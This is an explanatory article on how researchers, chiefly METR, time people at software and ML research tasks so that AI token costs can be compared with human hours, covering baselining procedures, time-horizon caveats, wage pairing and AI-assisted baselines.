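# Measuring the human time a research task takes for AI cost comparisons

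## The human hour as a unit for AI cost

Analysts usually compare the cost of AI and human work on a task that both can do. AI work is billed in tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, which software counts as the model runs. Nobody counts the hours of human work by default, so someone has to hire people and time them at the task, or ask an expert to guess. Most of the data concern software and machine-learning research, especially the tasks of METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own.

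### Tokens and dollars

A token can be a single character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb for English of about four characters, or three-quarters of a word, per token. Providers set separate prices for input tokens, which are the text that goes into the model, and output tokens, which are the text it generates. Output tokens include the "reasoning" tokens that some models generate before answering and that the customer never sees. Input that the model has already processed can be much cheaper to reuse if it is stored in a cache.

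The split matters because a good deal of AI research work now runs through agents: a model works in a loop, issuing a command, reading the result and choosing the next command, with much of the earlier history going back in as input each time. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), agentic coding tasks used on average about 3,500 times as many tokens as single-round reasoning tasks, and input tokens drove the cost. One analysis of brain-imaging data, which *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026) breaks down by token type, gives an idea of the proportions:

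| Kind of token | Millions of tokens | List price per million | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.89 | $15 | $13 |
| Input written to the cache | 19.9 | $3.75 | $75 |
| Input read from the cache | 180.2 | $0.30 | $54 |
| Other input | under 0.03 | $3 | under $1 |

The whole job came to about 201 million tokens and $140. The model wrote only 0.89 million of those tokens, less than a two-hundredth of the total. Both counts are correct, so a token figure is close to useless unless its author states which tokens it covers.

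Dollar figures avoid this problem because prices already weight each kind of token, but they date quickly. In September 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the price of AI was falling thirteenfold a year, so a dollar figure from the previous autumn could be out by an order of magnitude. A token count stays accurate for the model and task that produced it, but it can't be applied directly to another model. OpenAI warns that models split the same text into tokens differently and generate different amounts of text, so a lower price per token doesn't guarantee a cheaper task. Even the same agent can use quite different numbers of tokens each time it runs the same task, and *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* found that this variation was larger on expensive problems.

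### Tokens per human hour

*Tokens per human hour* is the rate for converting between human and AI work. It equals the tokens an AI uses per successful completion of a task, divided by the hours the task takes a person.

> tokens per human hour = tokens per successful completion ÷ human time in hours

Suppose an agent attempts a bug fix four times, uses 150,000 tokens on each attempt, and succeeds three times. That is 600,000 tokens for three successes, or 200,000 per success. If the fix takes a person two hours, the rate is 100,000 tokens per human hour. If the two-hour estimate is wrong and the fix takes a person one hour, the rate is 200,000, even though the agent's token use and success rate are the same.

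The human time for the brain-imaging job is very uncertain because nobody timed a person doing the analysis by hand. The researcher who used the system estimated afterwards that it had saved roughly three months. At 167 working hours a month, that is about 500 hours, which gives 400,000 tokens per human hour counting all tokens, 1,800 counting only output tokens, and an AI cost of 28 cents per human hour. If the true saving were closer to six weeks, all three rates would roughly double.

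The most obvious use of the rate is to compare prices. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* assumed that OpenAI's model GPT-5 needed 100,000 to 1 million tokens for a software task that takes a person an hour. At $10 per million output tokens, the task would cost $1 to $10, compared with $50 to $100 for an engineer. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the METR paper that much of this field builds on, priced human time at $143.61 an hour, the average salary of a Google engineer divided by 2,000 hours. More than 80% of the agents' successful runs cost less than a tenth of what the person would have cost. Those models date from early 2025 or before, and the comparison leaves out the cost of failed runs, which the definition above includes.

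The rate can also convert a stock of computing power into a number of workers, which is why Epoch AI wanted it. The number of workers is the tokens the hardware can produce in a day divided by the tokens that match a person's eight-hour day. Hardware that produces a billion tokens a day supplies 1,250 worker-equivalents at 100,000 tokens per human hour, and 625 at 200,000. People who worry about AI speeding up AI research care a lot about this number because it is a proxy for the size of the AI research staff a company could run. Overestimating the human time favors the AI in both uses, because it makes each human hour look cheaper to replace and the same chips look equivalent to more researchers.

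### Baselines and the geometric mean

A *baseline* is one recorded attempt by a person at a task that an AI also attempts, and the person who makes it is a *baseliner*. The *human time* of a task is the single duration that an evaluator assigns to it as the time a person takes. Human times for METR's tasks range from seconds to hours. Picking out the shell script from a list of four file names takes 3 seconds. Finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, and working out from examples how to convert one data format into another takes 56 minutes. Rewriting a trading-simulation tool to run thirty times faster on a graphics chip takes 8 hours.

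When several people have finished a task, METR combines their times using the *geometric mean*, which for two people is the square root of the product. If one takes 1 hour and the other 4, the human time is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, while the ordinary average would be 2.5. Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean because completion times are roughly log-normal (their logarithms follow a bell curve) and because it predicted the success of AI models better than the ordinary mean did. METR's David Rein explained in the AXRP podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* that some people take much longer than others, and METR doesn't want their times to dominate the estimate.

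That is a good reason if the aim is to rank tasks by difficulty, but less clearly so if the aim is to estimate costs. An employer who gives the task to both people pays for five hours of work, while counting two hours for each person gives only four. In practice, ordinary averages would raise METR's figures by about 25%, according to Thomas Kwa, one of the paper's lead authors.

METR's best-known measure based on human times is the *time horizon*. This is the time people need for tasks that METR predicts an AI will complete with a given probability, usually 50%. METR makes the prediction by fitting a curve to the AI's successes and failures. An AI with a 50% time horizon of two hours has a predicted 50% chance of completing a task that takes people two hours.

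### Human time is not running time

In a January 2026 note on the limits of the time-horizon measure, Kwa, who works at METR, describes the horizon as the amount of "serial human labor" that AIs can replace with a 50% success rate. Kwa put this point first because so many people had read "two-hour horizon" as meaning that the AI can work for two hours before it goes wrong. Kwa adds that when AIs do solve a task, they are usually much faster than people. "Serial" means that each piece of the work depends on the piece before. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems, which METR counts as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because a thousand people could share them out. An employer would still have to pay for 1,000 hours of work, but an AI that solved the problems would only have shown that it can do one-hour tasks.

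METR says agents are "typically several times" faster than people on tasks the agents complete, partly because they write code in one go and look fewer things up. It doesn't publish exact running times because, it says, they vary greatly with the company serving the model and with the agent's setup. Other measurements vary widely. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), which covered a range of occupations, found that agents needed 88.3% less time than people on tasks that both completed, or about an eighth of the time. OpenAI's GDPval test of professional tasks found AI to be roughly a hundred times faster and cheaper than people. As Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) noted, that figure counts only the model's computing time and the provider's bill, and leaves out the people who would have to oversee the work.

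An hour of running time is therefore a different unit from a human hour, and the token rate for one can't be used for the other. *EpiBench* (2026), a test of research workflows, reports both times. Its PhD-level expert needed about 39 hours for the full set, and the models ran for between 7 and 26. Kimi-K2.5 used 37.7 million tokens in just under 16 hours, which is 2.4 million per hour of running time but a little under 1 million per hour of the expert's time. Even the second figure isn't a true conversion rate between tokens and expert hours, because the agents were far less successful than the expert and many of their tokens produced nothing useful.

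Some counts of AI workers are based only on the hours agents run. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimated for Epoch AI that the AI chips projected for 2025 to 2027 could run enough top-tier agents to match the weekly working hours of 140 to 700 million full-time employees. An agent that never stops runs for 168 hours a week, so it counts as a little over four people on 40-hour weeks, regardless of how much it gets done. Li and Bye acknowledge this and note that agents can also work much faster than people, with varying quality. A count in human hours would have to account for both the speed and the failures.

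Kwa's note gives other warnings about using METR's numbers. The horizons are imprecise. METR estimated 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Horizons also differ by orders of magnitude between kinds of work, and on tasks where the AI has to operate a computer by looking at the screen, they were 40 to 100 times shorter than on software. A horizon also doesn't translate directly into hours saved. To calculate those, Kwa writes, one would have to measure how long a person spends prompting the AI, waiting for it, checking its output and doing the rest by hand. Tokens per human hour has the same limitation, because it covers the cost of the AI's part of the job but not the supervisor's wages.

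### What fixes a human hour

Kwa also concedes that different conventions about baseline times could change the results by more than a factor of 1.25. These conventions are separate choices, and researchers who publish a human time can handle one carefully without doing the same for the others.

The measured time depends on who does the task. METR's baseliners are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity with about five years' experience on average, and Kwa expects that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster. Rein considered using random people off the street but rejected the idea because they don't do these tasks in real life. Timing only people who can do the task, however, leaves their years of training out of the measurement. Daniel Filan, the AXRP interviewer, noted that someone who knows how to solve a simple differential equation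 may need no longer for it than someone else needs to multiply two two-digit numbers by hand. Rein replied that METR wants to factor expertise out, so anyone pricing labour has to account for it through the hourly wage.

Skill is also distinct from *context*, the knowledge of a particular project that an outside expert lacks and the task description doesn't supply. A brilliant engineer may be slower in an unfamiliar codebase than the mediocre engineer who wrote it. METR suggests thinking of its two-hour tasks as ones that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours, and says that its times probably overestimate what an expert would need in their day-to-day job.

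The human time also depends on what counts as finishing a task. On most of METR's longer tasks, a baseliner has to reach a set score, and only the attempts that reach it count toward the human time. On a group of seven research-engineering tasks, people instead had a fixed eight hours to do as well as they could, so the human time is set at eight hours and their scores were used to set the passing score.

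Researchers may have timed people doing a task or only estimated how long it would take. Of the 169 tasks that Kwa and colleagues tally, 148 had human baselines, and researchers estimated the length of the other 21. In a note, Kwa relays a point from Tom Cunningham, a METR colleague, that most of the longer tasks have no baselines, so a consistent error in estimating their length could mislead METR about how much AI progress sped up in 2025.

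## How people are timed on a task

Few evaluators time people at all. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) checked about fifteen well-known benchmarks for AI agents and found clear human completion times in the original paper for only one, GAIA, a test of general-purpose assistants. The papers for SWE-bench, WebArena and OSWorld, three of the most widely used, contain none. METR has done far more timing than most, and its procedure differs between the three groups of tasks that Kwa and colleagues used in 2025:

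| Group | Tasks | What METR asks of the person | Human time |
|---|---|---|---|
| HCAST | 97, from 1 minute to 30 hours | Reach a target score as fast as possible | Geometric mean of successful attempts |
| RE-Bench | 7 | Get the best possible score in 8 hours | 8 hours for every task |
| SWAA | 66, from 1 to 30 seconds | Choose or type one answer | Geometric mean of successful attempts |

HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) covers software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. RE-Bench (Research Engineering Bench) consists of open-ended problems in machine-learning research. SWAA (software atomic actions) consists of single steps, such as picking the right file from a list.

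### A baseline from start to finish

An HCAST task has written instructions (from a sentence to a few paragraphs), starting material such as code or data, and a program that scores the result. METR had someone complete every task at least once to make sure the instructions were sufficient. It doesn't count those trial runs as baselines, because its own staff did many of them and conditions varied.

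For the baseline, METR staff pick someone whose background seems to fit the task. Rein told AXRP that they do this by hand and sometimes misjudge the fit, for instance when a task requires a tool the person has never used. METR's Neev Parikh described three sources of people for RE-Bench in *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, a December 2024 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. They were professional contacts of METR's staff, graduate students in top PhD programmes, and applicants for engineering jobs at METR, who did a task as one of the later rounds of hiring. Most people did only one task.

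The baseliner then logs in to the environment that the AI agent works in. In the 2025 study, both used Vivaria, an open-source platform METR had built for testing agents, so the person had the same machine, the same files and generally the same instructions. METR records the person's screen and audio, and reviewers check the recordings for cheating. It asks people to finish as quickly as they can and pays bonuses for succeeding and for beating other baseliners' times. Few salaried engineers compete with colleagues on speed like this, so an hour of baseline time probably represents faster, more concentrated work than an average hour at a desk.

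When the baseliner submits an answer, the scoring program gives it a score from 0 to 1. Many tasks only allow a 0 or a 1. For the others, METR manually sets a threshold that the baseliner tries to reach. Automatic scoring makes it practical to run the same task hundreds of times, but the program can only score answers in a format it recognises. As a result, the tasks are tidier than most research, but they include the extra work of figuring out what the program will accept.

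METR then reviews the attempts and discards those that failed or had other problems, such as the use of unauthorized AI tools. Of about 460 attempts at the HCAST tasks in the study, 286 remained.

Kwa and colleagues used over 800 baselines, totaling 2,529 hours. Of these, 249 were on SWAA tasks and took seconds each. The other 558 account for nearly all the hours and averaged about four and a half hours each, including failures. HCAST tasks with any successful attempts had only three or four each. A METR researcher explained in a comment under *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* that baselining had already cost more than $150,000, so METR made about as few tasks as it could while keeping the error bars acceptable.

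METR (2026) moved its evaluations from Vivaria to Inspect in January. Inspect is an open-source framework from the UK government's AI Security Institute, and it includes a tool for running human baselines. According to *Human Agent*, the institute's guide to that tool, the person logs in to the AI's working environment and types short commands to read the instructions, start or pause the clock, write a note, submit an answer or give up. Inspect records the terminal session by default.

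Giving a person and an AI the same instructions takes some work, because many benchmarks keep part of the instructions in the software that runs the AI, where a person would never see them. The Institute had to rewrite one set of cybersecurity puzzles for this reason. The evaluator also has to decide whether people can check their score before submitting, which is optional in Inspect. People who can check will stop once they pass, while those who can't have to spend time making sure their answer is right, and on HCAST a premature submission ends the attempt. This setting alone could lead two careful evaluators to record quite different times for the same task.

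### Working to a target or working for eight hours

On HCAST, METR sets a target score and measures how long people take to reach it, so the time depends on the target. If METR had asked for a tenfold speed-up of the trading simulation instead of a thirtyfold one, people would presumably have finished sooner with the same starting code. This isn't a problem for a cost comparison as long as the AI has to meet the same target, which METR requires.

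METR paid baseliners for up to eight hours per task, so this method provides little information about tasks that take people longer. *Notes*, by an HCAST contributor, argues that the cut-off makes the times for hard tasks too short, because the average leaves out anyone who would have needed twelve hours.

In RE-Bench, METR instead fixes the time and measures the score. This suits problems that have no natural end. One task is to make a script that fine-tunes a language model (trains it further on new data) run as fast as possible without changing the result, and the script can nearly always be made a little faster. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting solution, and 1 means matching a reference solution by the task's designer. Parikh said that designers spent from a few days to about a week on these solutions, so most people don't reach 1 in eight hours, though some exceed it.

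METR sets the pass mark for an AI at the average score of the people who worked for between seven and nine hours.

Suppose five people work for eight hours each and score 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 1.2. The pass mark is their average, 0.6, and the human time is eight hours. If the task were much easier and all five scored twice as much, the pass mark would be 1.2, but the human time would still be eight hours. METR set the eight hours in advance, so the experiment measures how much people get done in that time rather than how long the task takes.

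An eight-hour rating on RE-Bench therefore means something different from an eight-hour rating on HCAST. In the example, three of the five people never reached 0.6, and the other two may have reached it well before the end, say after four and six hours. Under the HCAST rule, which only counts successes, the human time would be √(4 × 6), or about 4.9 hours, and it could never be more than eight. If an AI uses 4 million tokens per success, the rate is 500,000 tokens per human hour with the eight-hour rating and about 820,000 with the HCAST rule, so the RE-Bench convention makes the AI look cheaper here.

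The RE-Bench data could give a time, because METR asked people to score their own work along the way. Take the average score of all the baseliners after one hour, two hours and so on, and call it S(t), where t is the number of hours. Reading the curve backwards then gives the human time for any score s:

> human time for score s = the smallest t at which S(t) reaches s

If people average a score of 0.05 after two hours, 0.3 after four and 0.6 after eight, an AI that scores 0.3 with 2 million tokens has matched four hours of human work, at 500,000 tokens per human hour. Under the pass-or-fail rule, the same run counts as a failure, and its tokens add to the cost of any successes the AI has in other runs. For open-ended research, the curve of human scores over time seems a better basis for comparing costs, because a partial result often has some value.

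The curve can be misleading for small improvements, however. Parikh said that people got very little done in the first two hours because they were reading up on the problem and getting their bearings, whereas the models wrote a solution within about three minutes and made some progress within fifteen. Any small improvement by an AI therefore counts as about two hours of human time, even if it was trivial and the person spent nearly all of that time preparing for bigger ones.

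Averaging scores across people also hides differences in how long each person took. If one person's score goes from 0 to 1 after two hours and another's does so after eight, the average score reaches 0.5 at two hours and stays there until the eighth hour. The curve therefore gives a human time of two hours for a score of 0.5, while the geometric mean of the two people's times is four hours. An analyst could avoid this by recording when each person first passed the score and averaging those times, but that again raises the question of what to do about people who never passed it.

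METR's graph of RE-Bench results runs to 64 hours, although it asked people to work for only eight. Points beyond eight hours represent the best of several people's separate attempts, not one person's longer effort. For the 16-hour point, METR repeatedly drew two people at random, kept the better score of each pair and averaged the results. The 64-hour point uses groups of eight. An employer could buy work this way, paying eight people to start from scratch and keeping the best result, but one person working for eight days would be able to use what they had learned on earlier days.

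METR gave people and AI equal time. Giving both the same dollar budget would have answered the cost question more directly, but Parikh said METR chose time because it was simpler. People cost much more per hour than tokens do, so the best split between labour and computing differs between people and AI. With a dollar budget, METR would have had to try several splits with many expensive baseliners.

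### Tasks that take seconds

METR's usual setup adds between a few seconds and tens of seconds to each measurement. An extra ten seconds is only 0.3% of an hour-long task, but it would make a two-second task appear to take six times its true length. METR needed tasks that short to include old models such as GPT-2 from 2019, whose time horizon came out at about two seconds.

METR built a separate web app for the SWAA tasks and had its own employees do them. The clock started after the person had read the general instructions and stopped as soon as they chose an answer, so the time included reading the question. People could answer multiple-choice questions only once, which kept them from clicking through the options until one worked. On questions with a blank to fill in, such as a missing word of code or a sum, they could keep trying until they got it right or skipped it. METR collected four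 attempts at each multiple-choice question and three at each of the others. It had written 71 tasks and dropped five that more than one person failed.

SWAA tasks, such as picking a file from a list, matter little for cost comparisons because nobody would hire a researcher to do them. But including them means that METR's data combine times measured in two different ways. SWAA times exclude the general instructions and everything else that comes before the question, while HCAST times include the time people spend getting oriented.

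### What the clock includes

METR staff watched recordings of 50 baselines and noted what people were doing. On tasks that took 5 to 15 minutes, people typically spent between 25% and 75% of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. A ten-minute task might therefore include between two and a half and seven and a half minutes of work on the problem.

If an AI uses 30,000 tokens per success on a task that takes a person ten minutes, the rate is 180,000 tokens per human hour. Counting only the time the person spends on the problem itself raises the rate to between 240,000 and 720,000.

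The higher figures aren't obviously better. An employee has to read a request before acting on it, and the employer pays for that time. The AI's token count also includes reading the instructions, so removing reading time only from the human side would make the comparison uneven. Learning how METR's platform accepts answers is different, because nobody does that in an ordinary job. But METR's review put both activities in one category, so the second can't be subtracted separately. It is probably safest not to base token rates on tasks that take only a few minutes.

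METR describes this overhead as fixed, meaning that it doesn't grow with the difficulty of the task, and five minutes of instructions would be about 1% of an eight-hour day. But the RE-Bench sessions suggest that preparation in a broader sense does grow. If people spend most of the first two hours of an eight-hour session understanding the problem, that is up to a quarter of the total. This doesn't seem to be a flaw in the measurement, since finding out what others have tried is a normal part of research, and Parikh thought it helped people later in the day.

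The review also found that people spent more than 25% of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, even though METR tried to design tasks that need little background knowledge. METR's example is how to do port forwarding, a way of routing network traffic that many engineers have set up before but not recently. Someone who worked with the same tools every day would have less to look up. If that cut the human hours by 25%, the tokens per human hour would rise by a third.

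Fifty recordings is a small sample of the more than 500 longer baselines, and METR calls it a small survey. Nobody can check the RE-Bench sessions this way, because METR didn't record them. Parikh said some people might have been uncomfortable being recorded or had sensitive information on their screens. Instead, METR has the scores people logged and, in some cases, notes about their ideas.

### Waiting for experiments

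Machine-learning research involves a lot of waiting. *Elapsed time* runs from the start of a task to the end, while *active time* excludes breaks and waiting. The two are often close for a bug fix, but they can be hours or days apart for an experiment.

In one RE-Bench task, a person has to predict the best combination of model size and training length for a training run of 5 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations. They can only carry out much smaller runs, of under 10¹⁶ operations each, and extrapolate from the results. Companies do the same on a far larger scale before committing to an expensive model.

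Imagine a researcher doing a job like this at work, with invented but plausible times:

| Step | Elapsed hours | Active hours |
|---|---|---|
| Write the code and start the first runs | 1 | 1 |
| Wait for the first runs | 2.5 | 0 |
| Read the results and start more runs | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Wait for the second runs | 2.5 | 0 |
| Fit a curve and write down the prediction | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total | 7 | 2 |

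If a person finishes a job in 7 hours but actively works on it for only 2, and an AI does the same job with 1 million tokens, the AI uses about 143,000 tokens per elapsed human hour or 500,000 per active human hour. Choosing between elapsed and active time changes the result by a factor of 3.5, more than most other choices in this kind of measurement.

Active time is usually the better match for tokens. An agent waiting for a training run generates no tokens unless it keeps checking on the run, so its token count measures active work. The researcher in the example can also spend the five hours of waiting on another project, which benefits the employer. Elapsed time makes more sense if the person has nothing else to do, as in a baseline where someone has set aside the day for a single task. A fixed eight-hour session like those on RE-Bench is closer to elapsed time, because a long run uses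 up part of the session whether or not the person has anything useful to do while waiting.

Computing is best kept as a separate cost. The host of The Cognitive Revolution put the price of renting an H100, a high-end AI chip, at about $2 an hour. If the experiments in the example need four of them for five hours, they cost about $40 whether a person or an AI planned them. An AI that thinks a hundred times faster than the researcher would also still need at least five hours to finish the job, because the experiments take that long to run.

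Evaluators who use human-baseline software still have to decide which clock to use. Inspect lets people pause the clock, so the recorded time depends on whether the evaluator has told them to pause it during a training run and whether they remember. For agents, the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect ai.util* documentation defines "working time" as total time minus known waits, such as the delay before retrying when a provider limits requests. According to the documentation, this figure can be too low because it also excludes work the agent does in parallel during a wait. A study that reports "working time" for the agent and unpaused time for the person would be comparing two different measures.

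Some researchers work out active time afterwards from records of what people did. In an analysis of its staff's sessions with coding agents, METR (2026) divided the day into ten-minute windows and counted each window in which the person had typed at least one message. Someone who sends one message at 9:01 and another at 9:35 gets 20 minutes, whether they spent the time in between reading the agent's code or taking a break. When a person runs several agents at once, METR counts each window only once. That avoids inflating the day's total, but it doesn't determine how to divide those ten minutes between the tasks, which is needed to calculate a cost per task.

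*The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), which tests agents on gathering information from the web and organising it into documents, used the edit history of Google Drive files to estimate an average human time of three hours per task. The history logs changes about every three minutes, which is less than 2% of the average, so the coarse logging is a minor problem. A larger problem is that the history only records changes to the document. If someone reads sources for forty minutes before typing anything, that time isn't recorded.

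## Skill, pay and tools of the people timed

General skill, unlike knowledge of a project, carries over from one employer to the next. Project knowledge can greatly affect how long a task takes. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers to fix issues in METR's own code. But differences in skill alone are enough to distort a cost comparison, partly because employers pay more for skilled people.

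### METR's contractors

Outside contractors did the timed work on HCAST and RE-Bench, and most of them attended one of the world's top 100 universities, according to Kwa and colleagues. They had about five years' experience on average, but the software engineers had more than the people in machine learning or security. The people timed on HCAST's machine-learning tasks were therefore probably somewhat more junior than those timed on its software tasks, although METR's analysis treats an hour of either group's work as the same unit.

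These contractors are a reasonable stand-in for the professionals a company could hire on the open market, but a worse one for the staff of a leading AI company, whose hours matter most for predicting how much AI will speed up AI research.

METR drew its people for RE-Bench from three sources (professional contacts, PhD students and job applicants), and these groups probably differ in skill. A professional contact may already do this kind of work for a living, while a student may know the theory better than the tools. A stronger group would lower the human time on HCAST, but on RE-Bench, where the human time is fixed, it would raise the pass mark.

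Suppose professional contacts average a score of 0.8 on an eight-hour task and job applicants average 0.4. An even mix of the two sets the pass mark at 0.6. If an agent uses 1 million tokens per run and reaches 0.6 in a quarter of its runs, it needs 4 million tokens per success, or 500,000 per human hour. If METR had recruited only applicants, the pass mark would be 0.4. The agent might reach that in half its runs, which would halve the rate to 250,000 tokens per human hour, even though the agent and the human time are the same.

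### Matching people to tasks

METR's staff had little choice but to match people to HCAST tasks by background. METR expects people with a few years of professional experience to be able to solve most of the tasks. But many competent programmers couldn't do some of the longer ones in a day, such as those that involve writing CUDA kernels (code that runs directly on a graphics chip) or finding a subtle bug in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library.

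The trouble is that the people who can do the hardest tasks may also be faster in general. If METR gives them the long tasks and gives more ordinary engineers the short ones, the long tasks will look shorter than they are for a typical worker. Here is an invented example, in which an AI uses exactly 100,000 tokens for each hour that a typical worker would need:

| Typical worker's time | Speed of the person chosen | Recorded time | Tokens per success | Tokens per recorded hour |
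|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | Typical | 1 hour | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 4 hours | 1.5 times typical | 2.7 hours | 400,000 | 150,000 |
| 16 hours | Twice typical | 8 hours | 1,600,000 | 200,000 |

The AI's efficiency is constant across task lengths. It appears to fall on longer tasks in the last column only because of the choice of people timed.

The same mismatch distorts estimates of how fast AI is improving. Going from one-hour to sixteen-hour tasks takes four doublings of the time horizon, but if the sixteen-hour tasks are recorded as eight hours, the recorded times show only three. If AI made that progress in 28 months, the horizon doubled every 7 months, but the recorded times would give a doubling time of about 9.3 months. Hiring people who are twice as fast for every task would halve all the horizons but leave the doubling time unchanged.

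In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. ErnestScribbler named only one bias that could change the doubling time but couldn't be tested, which is that harder tasks may have had stronger baseliners, and asked METR for the data needed to test it.

Such a test would presumably need to identify which attempts came from the same person. An analyst could then fit a simple model to the times:

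> log(time) = difficulty of the task + slowness of the person + random error

An analyst can correct task times for how fast each person works only if different people do some of the same tasks. When several engineers all do both an easy task and a hard one, the analyst can compare their times to work out who is fast. If the best people only ever do the hardest tasks, the analyst can't distinguish a hard task done by a fast person from an easier task done by a slow one. HCAST tasks with any successes have only three or four successes each, so the estimate might be rough even if the analyst knew who everyone was.

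The direction of the bias isn't certain either. If the METR employees who did the SWAA tasks are faster than METR's contractors, the shortest tasks also look too short, which would offset some of the compression at the long end. A comparison restricted to HCAST wouldn't show this offset, because contractors did all of the HCAST tasks.

### Pairing hours with wages

The cost of human work is the wage multiplied by the hours:

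> human cost = hourly wage × hours worked

The hourly wage and the number of hours have to describe the same people. A skilled person costs more per hour but needs fewer hours. These differences partly cancel out in the total cost, but only if the analyst takes both numbers from the same group.

Suppose a contractor needs six hours for a task and earns $75 an hour. An expert needs two hours and earns $150 an hour. An AI completes the task with 9 million tokens for $45.

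| Whose hours | Whose wage | Human cost | AI cost as a share of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor's | Contractor's | 6 × $75 = $450 | 10% |
| Expert's | Expert's | 2 × $150 = $300 | 15% |
| Contractor's | Expert's | 6 × $150 = $900 | 5% |
| Expert's | Contractor's | 2 × $75 = $150 | 30% |

The two consistent comparisons differ modestly, at 10% and 15%. Using the expert's wage with the contractor's hours gives $900, which is twice what the contractor would cost and three times what the expert would, so the AI looks far less expensive by comparison than it is. Using the contractor's wage with the expert's hours makes it look far more expensive. In general, if an expert earns *w* times as much as a contractor and takes a fraction *r* of the time, combining expert wages with contractor hours overstates the contractor's cost by a factor of *w* and the expert's by a factor of 1/*r*.

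In this example the expert is also cheaper to hire, so an employer who can find one should compare the AI's cost with $300, not $450. But such experts are often busy or work for somebody else, so the contractor may be the real alternative to the AI.

In METR's own cost comparison, Kwa and colleagues priced human time at a Google engineer's pay, about $144 an hour, but the times mostly come from METR's contractors. If Google engineers would finish in half the time, METR's figure is twice what hiring them would cost. If the contractors would accept less than Google pay, the figure is too high for them as well. Either error would favour the AI, but probably not by enough to overturn the finding. If the true human cost were half the published figure, a run listed at a tenth of the human cost would still cost only a fifth of it.

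There is no standard price to use instead. Epoch AI assumed $50 to $100 an hour for a software engineer. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that getting two baselines for each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours of specialist time and cost more than a million dollars, or over $300 an hour. These figures may all be reasonable for the people they describe. An analyst makes the last mistake in the table by paying specialists $300 an hour and then pricing their hours at $75 because that's what a software engineer earns.

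Pay in a study can also differ from the market wage. The hourly cost of a METR baseliner, for instance, should include bonuses. In a separate study, METR paid open-source developers by the hour to work on their own projects. Developers might accept much less for that than for working on an employer's project, so the study's pay rate may be a poor guide to their market wage.

Adjusting for wages can't correct a count of AI workers, because the count doesn't use wages. The AI in the example uses 1.5 million tokens per contractor hour or 4.5 million per expert hour. Hardware that produces a billion tokens a day matches about 83 contractors or 28 experts working eight-hour days. Both numbers are right, but if a reader took "83 researchers" to mean experts, the count would be about three times too high.

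### Hours that already contain AI

METR let people use AI tools on RE-Bench but not on HCAST. Kwa and colleagues note that this may have raised the human scores on RE-Bench. Since those scores set the pass mark, the AI agents had to match people who had some help from AI. The RE-Bench paper dates from 2024, when AI tools were much weaker than they are now.

A human baseline can include AI tools, because most companies deciding whether to give a task to an agent would otherwise give it to someone who uses AI. The cost of that person's work then includes the tokens they use, which an analyst can easily leave out or count twice.

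Take a task that requires eight hours without AI. With an assistant, the same person finishes in four hours and the assistant uses 1 million tokens. An agent working alone needs 2.4 million tokens per success. There are now three possible rates:

- 2.4 million ÷ 8 = 300,000 tokens per unaided hour
- 2.4 million ÷ 4 = 600,000 tokens per assisted hour
- (2.4 million − 1 million) ÷ 4 = 350,000 extra tokens per assisted hour saved

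The 600,000 figure compares the agent's tokens with the person's time but ignores the person's tokens. A company that hands the task to the agent saves four hours of labour and also the million tokens that the assistant would have used, so its token use rises by only 1.4 million. For a company whose staff already work with AI, 350,000 is the more useful number. In dollars, the solution is to put the assistant's bill on the human side:

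> cost of an assisted human attempt = hourly wage × active hours + cost of the assistant's tokens

The cost of a researcher's AI tokens used to be small enough to ignore. By mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 worth a day, up from $162 in July, and the top tenth were using more than $7,000, according to *一天烧7000美元！OpenAI研究员疯狂用AI写代码* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Kelly (2026) gives similar daily figures from the same OpenAI post in *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens*. OpenAI valued the tokens at its public prices, so the figures show what an outside customer would pay, not what OpenAI spends.

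Spread over an eight-hour day, $600 is $75 an hour, about half of the Google wage that METR used. For the top tenth, it is at least $875 an hour, or six times that wage. These conversions are rough, because agents can run while the researcher is asleep. But they suggest that tokens now make up most of the cost of a "human hour" for the heaviest users at OpenAI.

The amount is also changing quickly. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson estimates that growth rate for OpenAI's researchers, again using public prices. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues report in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. An assisted baseline may therefore describe a different way of working from one measured a few months later, so it needs a date, the model's name and a token count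 to remain usable.

Counts of AI workers can include the same tokens twice. At 200,000 tokens per human hour, a billion tokens a day supplies 625 worker-equivalents. If a company's researchers already use 400 million of those tokens in their own work, only 375 worker-equivalents are left. Adding all 625 to the staff would overstate the company's research capacity, because the researchers' productivity already depends on some of those tokens.

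### Finding people who will work without AI

Unaided hours avoid this problem, but they are getting harder to measure. From August 2025, METR ran an experiment in which developers listed tasks from their own open-source projects and were randomly assigned to do each one with or without access to AI. It collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers with a median of ten years' experience. In February, METR (2026) reported that the results were unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

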